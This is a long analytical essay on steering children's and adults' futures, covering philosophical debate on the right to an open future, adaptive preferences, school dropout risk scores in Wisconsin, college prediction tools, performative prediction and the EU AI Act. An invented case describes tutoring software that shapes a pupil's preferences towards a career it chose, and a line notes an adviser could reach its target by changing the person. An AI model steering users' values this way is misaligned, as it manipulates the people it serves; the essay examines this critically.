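3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will hold these rights.
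4. So when they are adults, nobody else may make those choices for them without such a justification.
5. So nobody may make those choices for them now without such a justification.

For a girl in Barbara's position, one protected choice is her occupation. If adults end her schooling so early that it becomes very hard for her to become a physician, they have already made part of that choice for her.

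Millum rejects the step from 4 to 5. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a young child cannot yet make autonomous decisions. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. The example is less convincing for acts that cannot be undone, since a man who lends his pen today can still refuse tomorrow, but not if the pen is destroyed. Millum also objects to the comparison with the baby's legs. Amputation is already wrong because it injures the baby now, and it removes the capacity to walk rather than access to particular walks. Leaving school early is only partly similar, since the child can still choose but has fewer options.

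The trust also needs a trustee, who needs a basis for making decisions. The trustee could choose what the child would choose if she were capable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out how hard this is to know about someone who has never been capable of choosing. Trustees therefore have a reason to leave decisions open where they can, instead of guessing which life would suit the child.

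Feinberg did not conclude that the judges had decided wrongly. The philosopher Bertram Bandman, in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), finds it puzzling that Feinberg sided with White rather than Douglas. White had imagined Amish children who wanted to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, but he thought losing two years of school was a small harm compared with the threat to the sect's survival. White said he would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg did reject one of Burger's reasons. Burger feared that extra schooling would let the State influence the children's religious future, and Feinberg replied that the State's purpose should be to let the children decide that future themselves.

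### The self that does the choosing

An upbringing adds or removes options and also forms the person who will choose among them. Feinberg saw that this seems to make self-determination impossible. A person needs a self to shape her own life, but other people formed that self when she was a child, and she could not have formed it herself without already having one.

He answered that the process is gradual. A baby has a temperament, and good parents respond to it. A toddler's likes and dislikes affect what the parents offer next. Each year the child contributes more to the person she is becoming, so self-determination is a matter of degree. Murdoch finds this plausible, if incomplete, and adds that parents who override the child's leanings at every stage may leave her with a smaller and smaller part in her own life.

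Following a child's leanings is not always good for her, though. Millum notes that a shy child benefits from practising social skills. Responding to a child at every stage may not be enough either. In the invented example of Hanna, the software that steered her towards nursing responded to her answers every day, but it had also chosen many of the exercises that produced those answers. What looked like her own contribution was therefore partly the software's.

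### Why openness has no simple measure

Feinberg wrote that education should send a child into adulthood "with as many open opportunities as possible". Taken literally, this standard would make much ordinary parenting wrong. Millum imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes an attractive job in another city. Her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She has closed some options for him, but few people would say that she has violated his rights.

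The philosopher Claudia Mills raised two further difficulties in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003). One is that there is no fixed way to count options. A school choosing between Latin and carpentry cannot work out which leaves more futures open, because the total depends on how finely one divides them. "Musician" may be one option, or forty if each instrument counts separately.

The other difficulty is that keeping every option open can prevent a child from becoming excellent at anything. Suppose a girl has ten hours a week to practise from the age of eight to eighteen, or about 5,000 hours in total. If she spends them all on the violin, she may have a chance at a musical career. If she divides them equally among ten activities, she gets 500 hours of each and almost certainly will not become a concert violinist, so a broad education closes options too. This is a fair defence of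 specialising early in some fields, and even of an adviser who suggests it, but it does not settle who should pick the field.

In *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues that an open future cannot be neutral between values. In the sense that seems to matter most to Feinberg, an option is open only if a person can take it seriously as a possible life. Parents who teach a child that everyone deserves consideration make thorough selfishness unthinkable to her, and they are right to. All parents use their own values to decide which options are worth keeping open. Amish parents do not think they are denying their children anything worth having. According to *Philosophy Now*, they believe exposure to other ways of life could deprive a child of salvation.

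If Ebels-Duggan is right, critics of the Amish have to argue that Amish beliefs about a good life are mistaken, and cannot claim merely to be protecting the child's freedom. But she also expects conscientious parents to offer a range of options on questions where the parents lack confidence. Future demand for a particular occupation ought to be one of those questions, because detailed forecasts have a poor record. A parent who is certain that cruelty is wrong may still have no idea whether illustrators will find work in ten years.

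Several philosophers make a more modest claim. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can choose when to eat, sleep or scratch himself but can't choose anything that affects the course of his life. Raz also thought that variety matters more than number, so hundreds of identical houses offer less choice than a city flat and a house in the suburbs. By this standard, an adviser that lists fifteen kinds of nursing offers a pupil less choice than one that lists nursing, illustration and carpentry.

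*Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (Lotz, 2006) argues that parents have a similar duty to help provide feasible and valuable options and to develop the child's ability to think critically about them. Millum finds such moderate views plausible but says they can't be derived from adult rights alone, because one must first decide which options matter. More recently, *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) argued that the justified claims rest on children's interests or on other familiar rights, and that the phrase "open future" only obscures them.

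That may be correct as philosophy without making much difference in practice. A school that drops the phrase still has to say which subjects a pupil will lose and how the loss may harm her. Two people who both accept Raz's modest standard could also disagree about whether it is enough that an Amish girl with eight years of school can farm, run a household, learn some trades and, with difficulty, leave the community.

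### When people come to like what they were given

Bandman thinks Barbara's right to an education should have outweighed her parents' wishes, partly because she and her parents might later have been grateful for the extra two years. But her parents could have made the same prediction about an Amish upbringing. A woman who became a physician after somebody insisted she go to high school and a woman who left school at fourteen and stayed on a farm may both be glad of the schooling they had. Each upbringing tends to produce adults who approve of it, so their gratitude is not evidence of which was better.

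Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, examined a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. If we judge the fox's welfare by whether he gets what he wants, he has lost nothing, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. This is an adaptive preference, formed when people adjust their wants to the options left to them. Elster thought this adjustment happens without the person noticing, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less.

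He also distinguished it from learning. Suppose a villager moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and soon prefers the village again, her preferences are just changing with her circumstances. If she still prefers the city after moving back, she has probably learned something about both ways of life.

Hanna changed her mind about nursing through practice and success, which is preference influence. It is not a clear case of sour grapes, because illustration was still on the adviser's third screen when she chose nursing. It would be closer to sour grapes if she applied to art college at seventeen, found that she lacked a portfolio, and then decided that she had never cared much for drawing.

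Elster's fox once wanted the grapes, but people who have been deprived for long enough may never have wanted anything better. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses such people in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and did not complain until a government programme told them they were entitled to more. Nussbaum compares what people have with a list of ten central capabilities, including health and the ability to plan one's own life. If someone falls below the minimum, her satisfaction does not show that she has enough. This test can identify serious deprivation without anyone having to work out how a preference arose, though people can dispute the list. It is less useful when a system steers a pupil from one decent life to another, since a nurse and an illustrator may both be well above the minimum.

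Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) combines a standard of basic well-being with more attention to the person's own reasoning. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under conditions that did not support flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it under better conditions. She warns outsiders not to assume that people with such preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats after the rest of her family may have made a sensible bargain to keep their support. Khader wants development workers to talk to her and improve her options before judging what she wants. Similarly, someone who suspects that an Amish woman has merely adapted to her circumstances could offer her evening classes and see whether she is interested.

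Later contentment is still some evidence that steering did no harm. How much depends on how likely she would be to feel content if the direction had been wrong for her. Let $G$ mean that a career suits a person and $C$ that she says she is content. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(G \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(C \mid G)\,P(G) + P(C \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nursing suits a pupil, and that among people who chose nursing without being steered, 90% of the well suited and 30% of the badly suited say they are content. If she chose it without being steered and says she is content, the chance that nursing suits her rises to 75%. But if years of encouraging lessons lead 80% of the badly suited to say they are content too, the same answer raises the chance only to about 53%.

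In the second case, a complaint would be stronger evidence than contentment is, because it would lower the figure from 50% to 33%. A school that wants to know whether its advice was good should therefore pay particular attention to former pupils who left the career it recommended. Likewise, people who left the Amish could have told the judges things that contented members could not, although leavers are not typical either.

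This scepticism can go too far. Everyone's values come partly from their upbringing, so if that influence disqualified a person's approval of their own life, nobody's approval would count. Approval carries more weight when the person has tried an alternative, or knows how other people shaped their wants and still accepts the result.

### Choices that change what a person values

Following a learner's current preferences does not always let an adviser avoid these problems, for reasons the philosopher L. A. Paul gives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Under the usual theory of rational choice, people estimate how likely each outcome is and how much they would value it, then pick the option with the best expected result. Paul argues that this method fails for some experiences because a person cannot know beforehand what the experience is like, and it may change what she values. Her imaginary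 example is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have done it all love it, but they say you can't understand it until you become one. Her real example is having a first child.

Suppose we could measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much Hanna values two careers at fourteen and how much she would value them after each of two possible educations.

| Hanna's values | Illustration | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
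| At fourteen | 8 | 5 |
| After two years centred on art | 9 | 3 |
| After two years centred on nursing | 4 | 8 |

Hanna's values at fourteen favour illustration, but she knows very little about nursing. Her later values favour whichever career she prepared for. An adviser that aimed for the highest later score would recommend art, which scores 9, over nursing, which scores 8. If better nursing lessons could raise nursing's score to 10, the adviser would recommend nursing instead, and it would have reached its target by changing Hanna. AI researchers have also studied this possibility in formal models.

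Paul suggests that people facing such choices can decide whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like. She is wary of letting statistics about other people replace a person's own view of her future. Her critics can reply that ignoring good evidence is hardly more authentic. Nurses' satisfaction would be useful information for Hanna, but it has the same weakness as the vampires' testimony. The job has changed the people who answer, and those who hated it may have left. Choosing a school subject is also less drastic than becoming a parent. Hanna could learn something about nursing from two weeks on a hospital ward, though not what thirty years of it are like.

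Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work towards a change of values over years, whereas Paul's examples can make such a change look sudden. In one example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she would like to love classical music, although it currently puts her to sleep. She has some idea that the music is worth loving, and she knows that the idea is incomplete. Callard calls her reason for taking the class a proleptic reason, meaning one that anticipates a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. A music service that followed only her current taste would never play her a symphony.

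This offers another answer to Feinberg's puzzle about self-determination. The student helps make herself by trying to see a value more clearly, guided by the person she hopes to become. She can do this without already having a finished self to design the next one. A teacher can steer her a great deal without taking over that effort.

Hanna could have aspired to be a nurse in this way, but in the invented case she did not. Aspiration also does not guarantee a good result, since a recruit to a cult may work hard to acquire its values. Still, because people can aspire, an adviser needs to know both what a learner likes now and what she is trying to become. Quiz answers and a log of careers she has looked up are poor evidence of the latter.

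### Questions for anyone who steers

People should know when a parent, a ministry or a piece of software is steering them. The Amish parents did well here, because their children could hardly have missed what life the community intended for them. Hanna saw a ranked list, but nobody told her that the tutor had taken its top entry as the goal of her lessons. Adults can be equally uninformed. Marek, a hypothetical 45-year-old shipping clerk, loses his job, and an employment office recommends a course in elderly care based on a forecast of local demand. He needs to know about the forecast, how uncertain it is, and whether the office has a target for filling care vacancies.

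Someone who knows about the steering may still be unable to refuse it. An Amish fifteen-year-old who wanted to attend high school would have had to defy her parents, her church and nearly everyone she knew. Marek is an adult, so he can already exercise his right to choose an occupation, which for a child is held in trust. But if the office stops his unemployment benefit when he declines the course, he may be no freer in practice than the girl. Steering people who cannot refuse is not always wrong. Six-year-olds cannot refuse to learn to read, and reading opens far more options to them than it closes.

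It also helps to list which options the steering closes and how long it would take to reopen them. Barbara's list included any profession that required a high-school diploma, unless she returned to education later. Hanna's included two years of drawing lessons, much as pupils in the German low track missed a second foreign language. Adults have usually tried more kinds of work and have a better idea of what they are giving up, but they have less time to reverse a mistake. If Marek spends three years training for a job that disappears, he will be nearly fifty when he starts again.

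It is hardest to establish whether people would accept how their wants were formed. Millum argues that when someone influences an adult's preferences, whether this violates his rights depends on the method. It would be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent to stop him wanting whisky, but not to explain that heavy drinking raises his risk of cancer. The same distinction applies to children, although they also need adults to teach them values before they can assess reasons.

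When Hanna is sixteen, her school could tell her how the software set the goal of her lessons, show her what she had missed, and offer her a term of art classes. If she still wanted to be a nurse, her answer would be worth more than if she had given it without knowing this, even though the lessons had helped to form her. Marek might take the care course reluctantly, get to know the residents and come to love the work. He would probably not mind that the course had changed him, but he might if he learned that the office had hidden vacancies for shipping clerks so that it could fill its places in elderly care.

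## Risk scores and course recommendations in American schools and colleges

American schools and colleges were using software to forecast students' results before they used it to match students to jobs. An early warning system estimates how likely each pupil is to drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of American public schools had some version of one by 2015. Colleges use similar models to estimate who will pass a course. Schools and colleges use these predictions, which don't rely on a demand forecast, to decide what help or advice a student gets. Researchers have compared some of the predictions with what happened years later.

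### From past records to a decision

To build such a model, analysts start with former students whose results they already know. They collect facts about each one, called features, such as attendance and test marks. A program learns which combinations of features went with graduating, then gives each current student a score, the estimated probability that they will graduate. The school sets a threshold, and students who score below it may get a phone call, a tutor or a different timetable.

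The score estimates how a student will do if the school treats her much as it treated similar students before. It doesn't estimate how much help would change her result. If $Y = 1$ means that a student graduates and $x$ stands for her features, the model estimates $P(Y = 1 \mid x)$, but a school with few tutors needs to know

$$\tau(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x, \text{tutor}) - P(Y = 1 \mid x, \text{no tutor})$$

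where both terms describe what would happen to the same kind of student if the school stepped in or did not.

Suppose Ben has a 40% chance of graduating and Ana has a 75% chance. Ben works nights to support his family, so a tutor would raise his chance only to 42%. Ana is stuck on algebra, and a tutor would raise hers to 90%. A school that ranks students by risk will give its only tutor to Ben, though Ana would gain far more. Ben might gain a great deal from money or a later start to the school day, but the school couldn't learn that from his score.

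### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012, which scored middle-school pupils across the state. Its models used more than 40 features, including race, gender, family income, test scores, absences, suspensions and the make-up of the school. Every year, the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation outcomes were known. Because pupils take years to graduate, the model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

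Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave pupils scores from 0 to 100. The threshold was 78.5, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, and nearly every score had a margin of error of about three points. A score of 74 meant high risk because it was below the threshold even with three points added. A score of 80 meant moderate risk because its range, about 77 to 83, included the threshold, and a score of 85 meant low risk. About 11% of pupils were labelled high-risk each year. The department advised schools to look at those pupils first but didn't require schools to act.

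Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 pupils against their later results. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk and just under 70% of the high-risk pupils. A randomly chosen graduate had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time. The system therefore ranked pupils fairly well, although most of those it marked as high-risk graduated on time.

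The scores greatly understated pupils' chances of graduating on time, and more so for some groups. Roughly 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35 graduated on time, as did roughly 80% of non-white pupils with a score of about 60. All these pupils were below the threshold, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much.

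Most of the gap between a score of 35 and a graduation rate of 80% was probably an error in the model. Dropout warnings are meant to prompt schools to help pupils graduate, which would make the low scores turn out wrong, so the gap could in principle mean that the warnings had rescued many pupils. But it is far larger than any benefit the researchers found.

They measured the benefit by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between labels, a method called regression discontinuity. The Finnish study of vocational admissions had used the same method with applicants.

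| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

These results are inconclusive. A gain of nearly five points would matter, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The comparison covers only pupils near the threshold, so it cannot show what happened to a pupil with a score of 40. It also measures only the effect of the label, so if a counsellor ignored the labels and helped everyone with a score around 78, the two groups would show no difference even if the help worked.

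Two randomised trials elsewhere also found little benefit from early warning systems. A federal trial in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no change in suspensions or in the share of pupils with low marks. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. One likely reason is that schools got a list of names without the staff or guidance to act on it. In Wisconsin, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores, so researchers can't tell whether pupils received help that didn't work or received no help at all.

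### How much the school already reveals

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average marks. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils who were not in the training data. Of the 11% of pupils the full model rated at greatest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% picked out by the school-level model.

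A Wisconsin grade has about 65,000 pupils, so a list of 11% of them has about 7,150 names. If help raises each listed pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either list produces about 360 extra graduates. The researchers conclude that the state could have targeted help just as well without collecting data on individuals. That conclusion depends on their assumption that help works equally well for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. The full model's list would contain about 500 more pupils who would not graduate without help, and if help worked best for them, that list would produce more extra graduates than the other.

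The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test were not on its list even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%. But counsellors in those pupils' schools have fewer others to look after. A list of schools also allows remedies that a list of pupils does not, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in places like New York City.

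In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students describe their shock at learning, late in their third year of high school, that the state had been labelling pupils green, yellow or red, based partly on race. American civil rights law allows a government to use race only if that use is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson (2023) suggests that preventing dropouts sounds like such an interest, but not if the system doesn't work. A civil liberties lawyer told her that a stigmatising label with no proven benefit might violate pupils' rights.

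The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023, along with a companion system that scored readiness for college and careers. It said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. In August 2026, its dashboard page still carried a notice that the future of both systems was under evaluation.

Graduation rates have risen since the scores disappeared. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* gives a record 92% for 2024–25. Most of those graduates were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running, so the rise doesn't show that schools do better without the scores. Pupils who were in eighth grade when the scores disappeared are due to graduate in 2028.

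### Course Signals and the chocolate test

Purdue University in Indiana began piloting Course Signals in 2007. The software used a student's marks, earlier record, background and activity on the course website to put a red, yellow or green light on the course page. Lecturers followed up with personal messages. In 2013 the university claimed that taking at least two courses with Signals raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48%. A Purdue researcher called two courses "the magic number", according to Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope*.

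Michael Caulfield, who directed blended learning at Washington State University's Vancouver campus, offered a more ordinary explanation in *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue* (2013), on his blog Hapgood. Students who drop out early have less time to take courses, so those who take two Signals courses are disproportionately students who stayed. Al Essa, who worked in educational software, tested the idea with a simulation in which students received chocolates instead of Signals courses. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears Meaningless* describes his finding that the chocolates could reproduce Purdue's pattern even though they had no effect on anyone.

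Suppose 1,000 students start college and 200 leave after the first term. The other 800 finish the year, and 90% of them return for a second. Each term, every student still enrolled has a 50% chance of getting a chocolate.

| Chocolates in the first year | Students | Return for second year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| One | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| Two | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Among the 800 who finished the year, 90% of every group returned. Two chocolates seem to raise retention by half because all 200 early leavers are in the top two rows, since nobody who left after one term could get a second chocolate.

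Purdue's own figures were also a reason for some caution. EDUCAUSE Review reported that 41.20% of students who had taken no Signals course graduated within four years, compared with 45.27% of those who had taken at least one and 38.65% of those who had taken two or more. Caulfield also found that the apparent effect on retention disappeared after the pilot, when many more students took at least one Signals course. In e-Literate's *Purdue's Non-Answer on Course Signals*, a Purdue researcher defends the work as a "straightforward analysis of retention rates" but agrees that it needed more research. Signals may still have helped some students, but the comparison could not show that it did.

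### Advisers, grants and recommended courses

Georgia State University in Atlanta assigned more staff to act on its predictions. Its system, launched in 2012, checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against about 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when it detects a problem. According to Dutta, the university hired enough advisers to contact students within about 48 hours. It also gave small grants to students who were doing well but owed a modest balance that might have stopped them from finishing. The university reports that graduation rates rose and the gaps between racial and income groups narrowed sharply.

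Dutta concludes that the model contributed least to the rise in graduation. This is plausible, but the rise alone can't confirm it, because the alerts, advisers and grants worked together and other things at the university may have changed too. An unpaid bill is easy to find without machine learning, and a grant pays it, whereas a Wisconsin counsellor who saw a red label on the screen had to work out both what was wrong and how to pay for a remedy. Dutta suggests comparing students just above and below the balance that triggers a grant, which would at least show the effect of the money.

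In 2011, Tristan Denley, a mathematician who was then provost of Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, introduced Degree Compass, software that recommends courses to students. He compared it to Netflix's film recommendations. The software uses past students' records to predict a student's grade in courses she has not yet taken. It then ranks courses by her predicted grade and their usefulness for her degree. A companion tool suggests majors in which she is likely to do well. She can still choose other courses or majors.

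Such a tool could save a student from spending a term and several hundred dollars on a course that she fails or that doesn't count towards her degree. But the expected grade is only a rough guide to which courses she should take. A leniently marked course will look like a good match for almost everyone unless the designers correct for the marking. A student may also have good reason to take a course in which she will get a C, such as needing statistics to become a psychologist. The more closely she follows the ranking, the less the college learns about how she would have done in other courses.

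### Students whose results nobody sees

Suppose a college uses an old model to advise 1,000 first-year students about chemistry. The model gives 800 of them an 80% chance of passing and the other 200 a 40% chance, so advisers steer those 200 into other subjects. The chemistry department has since improved its teaching for beginners, and 70% of the 200 would now pass, but nobody knows this.

At the end of the year, 640 of the 800 students who took chemistry have passed, exactly as the model predicted, and the college concludes that its model is excellent. But 140 of the 200 students with low scores, who never took the course, could have passed it. The college can't discover this mistake by checking its records, because they would look the same if the model had been right about the 200. Retraining the model on the new results wouldn't help either, since they include no students with low scores.

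A few students might ignore the advice and do well, but they are probably the most determined of the 200, so the college can't infer much about the rest from their results. The college would learn more by choosing 20 of the 200 at random and encouraging them to take chemistry. If the model were right that 40% would pass, about eight of the 20 would pass, and the chance of 14 or more passing would be less than 1%, so a result that high should make the college doubt the model. But if the model is right, about 12 of the 20 will fail a course that they might otherwise have avoided. The college could reduce this harm by drawing the 20 at random from volunteers and keeping failures off their records, though volunteers might not be typical of the 200.

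### Performative prediction

In the chemistry example, the model determines which results the college gets to see. A model can also change the results themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. They replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with settings $\theta$. The model's average error, or performative risk, is then

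$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $Z$ is a student's features and outcome, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about her. The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to judge them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a loop in which developers fit a model, its use shifts the data, and they fit it again.

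An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows where the loop can lead. Half of a college's students have strong school records ($X = 1$) and half have weak ones ($X = -1$). The model predicts that a student will pass with probability $0.5 + \theta X$. Lecturers give more attention to students with high predictions, so the true probability is

$$0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2\,\theta X$$

Before anyone uses a model, 70% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group pass. A model trained on those results predicts the same rates, but once lecturers act on its predictions, the pass rates become 74% and 26%. After several rounds of retraining, the predictions settle at 75% and 25%.

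| Model | Predicted pass rates | Actual pass rates once in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| After repeated retraining | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The retrained model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often students pass. An auditor who compared its predictions with the results would find nothing wrong. Yet the model has widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to 50. The model with the lowest error does even more damage because it exaggerates the difference between the groups, which makes their results more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

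The harm comes from what lecturers do with the predictions. If they gave the extra attention to students with low predictions instead, so that the last term became $-0.2\,\theta X$, retraining would settle at about 67% and 33%, and the gap would shrink. Wisconsin's dropout system was meant to work this way.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that developers can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes. He also showed that such predictions can be useless. In an extreme case, expectations are so powerful that any probability the model assigns comes true. A model that gives every student a 50% chance of passing is then calibrated but doesn't distinguish between students. If a model gives everyone a 100% chance, everyone passes, and if it gives everyone no chance, everyone fails. Both models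 are always right, so the college can't use accuracy to choose between them.

### Educators on AI and career exploration

Generative AI could create the same loop in career education, because a chatbot can suggest a career and then treat the child's response as evidence of what interests her. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, interviewed 15 educators in one Midwestern city about how they would want such a tool to work. The group included teachers, a school counsellor, school leaders and homeschooling parents. In sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, they discussed their practice, watched a short video of a possible system and sketched one they would use, and twelve of them finished a design.

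Several thought AI could show children jobs that neither their parents nor their teachers would think of, but they also feared it would steer children towards particular careers too early. A district leader for career education warned against "pigeonholing" five- to nine-year-olds. One father had noticed his son's interest in technical subjects but deliberately avoided telling him that he would become an engineer. He thought the system in the video brought up careers too quickly. Schools already apply some of this pressure. One principal said her pupils had to choose two high-school pathways by February of eighth grade, when they are about fourteen.

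The educators wanted to control several parts of the system separately:

- **Sources.** The district leader wanted the AI to draw on materials she had chosen before it looked elsewhere. A homeschooling parent wanted adults to enter as little as possible about a child, so that their assumptions would not limit the suggestions.
- **Inferences.** A technology teacher wanted a timeline of each moment when the AI decided what a pupil was interested in. Another teacher warned that bored pupils would click at random and leave "junk data".
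- **Memory.** One design kept a pupil's interests from session to session, and another ruled this out because of school privacy rules. In a third, pupils could download their own record and choose whether to upload it next time.
- **Access and follow-up.** Seven proposed summaries for educators, mostly to start a conversation with the pupil. One participant wanted administrators to see only group results and career counsellors to see individual ones.

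If Hanna, the invented pupil whose tutor and adviser steered her towards nursing, had seen a timeline of the software's inferences, she could have found the day it began to treat nursing as her goal. She could then have corrected it before two years of lessons made nursing her actual goal.

The study is good evidence of what some thoughtful adults worry about, but it can't show whether their controls would work. Nobody used a working system, and no pupils took part. The researchers' video had also introduced some of the options that participants later chose. A busy teacher may never open the settings, and the science teacher in the study who taught about 170 pupils would have little time to check a timeline for each.

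### The European Union's rules

No American federal law deals specifically with such systems, but the European Union's AI Act does. It classes AI as high-risk when it is used to decide who gets into a school or course, assign people to institutions, or judge what level of education someone should receive. It also classes AI that evaluates what students have learned as high-risk, including when a system uses the result to steer their learning.

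These rules would clearly cover software that sorted ten-year-olds into German school tracks, and would probably cover a tutoring program that set a pupil's lessons from her quiz answers. They might not cover a careers program that only ranked occupations, even if it influenced her more. It is less clear whether they cover dropout scores, which the Act doesn't name. The answer may depend on whether a school uses the scores to decide what education a pupil gets.

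Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Schools must assign competent staff to oversee the systems and tell students when one helps make decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using one. Students can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

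Human oversight may be the weakest of these duties. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) favours matching the amount of oversight to the risk, but it also cites an argument by Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, that people are unable to do the job that oversight rules give them. An adviser at the invented college would have had full authority to overrule the chemistry model but no reason to, because its record was perfect. The rights assessment could help more if it made the college ask what happened to the 200 students who never took the course.

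These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). A pupil whose school assigns her to a course in September 2027 will have to rely on older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which already limit fully automated decisions.

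## China's talent forecasts and the closing of degree programmes

China's government uses forecasts to decide which degree programmes universities offer, whereas American schools and colleges mostly use predictions to decide whom to advise or help. In February 2023 five ministries told universities to adjust about 20% of their programmes by 2025, by opening new ones and dropping those that no longer suited the economy. A programme here means one major at one university, so marketing taught at fifty universities counts as fifty programmes.

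### Who decides

The ministries' order (Ministry of Education, *普通高等教育学科专业设置调整优化改革方案*, 2023) divides the work among several parts of government. Industry departments forecast how many workers their sectors need, and the labour authorities warn about majors tied to shrinking industries. Each province publishes one list of majors to expand and another of majors to restrict, and must stop enrolment in programmes where too few graduates find work. Universities propose most changes, but a programme that has enrolled nobody for five years loses its approval.

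In August 2025 the Communist Party's leading group for education issued an action plan for 2025 to 2027, which put the central authorities in charge of coordinating the changes. *Universities adjust majors for strategy* (Zou, 2025) describes a "green channel" that lets the education ministry immediately approve majors linked to new strategic priorities. A university can now create a major and enrol students in it within the same year, according to Times Higher Education's *China aims for 'agile' education with fast-track degree approvals* (2025). Two years earlier, the ministries wanted universities to give a year's notice of new programmes.

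### The Talent Weather Forecast

Many of the forecasts are supposed to come from a national platform on talent supply and demand, known as the "Talent Weather Forecast". The education ministry announced on 28 August 2025 that a trial run had begun. According to a summary in Xi'an Jiaotong University's *它山之石资料汇编* (2025), the platform combines data from government, universities and recruitment agencies. Its six functions include tracking graduates' employment, forecasting the needs of industries and issuing warnings about particular majors.

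The ministry does not appear to have published how the platform makes its forecasts, how many years they cover, how large their errors are or how much weight officials give them when closing a programme. The best clue to the models is a national call for research proposals, *2025年度全国教育科学规划高校毕业生就业研究专项指南* (2025). Officials wanted forecasting techniques, a model to match supply with demand, and a map of the skills that link people, majors and jobs, built with large AI models. But they also asked for a technical plan for the platform and allowed two years for the work, so the results were not due until long after the trial run began. The call is evidence of what officials hoped to build, and the finished system may be simpler.

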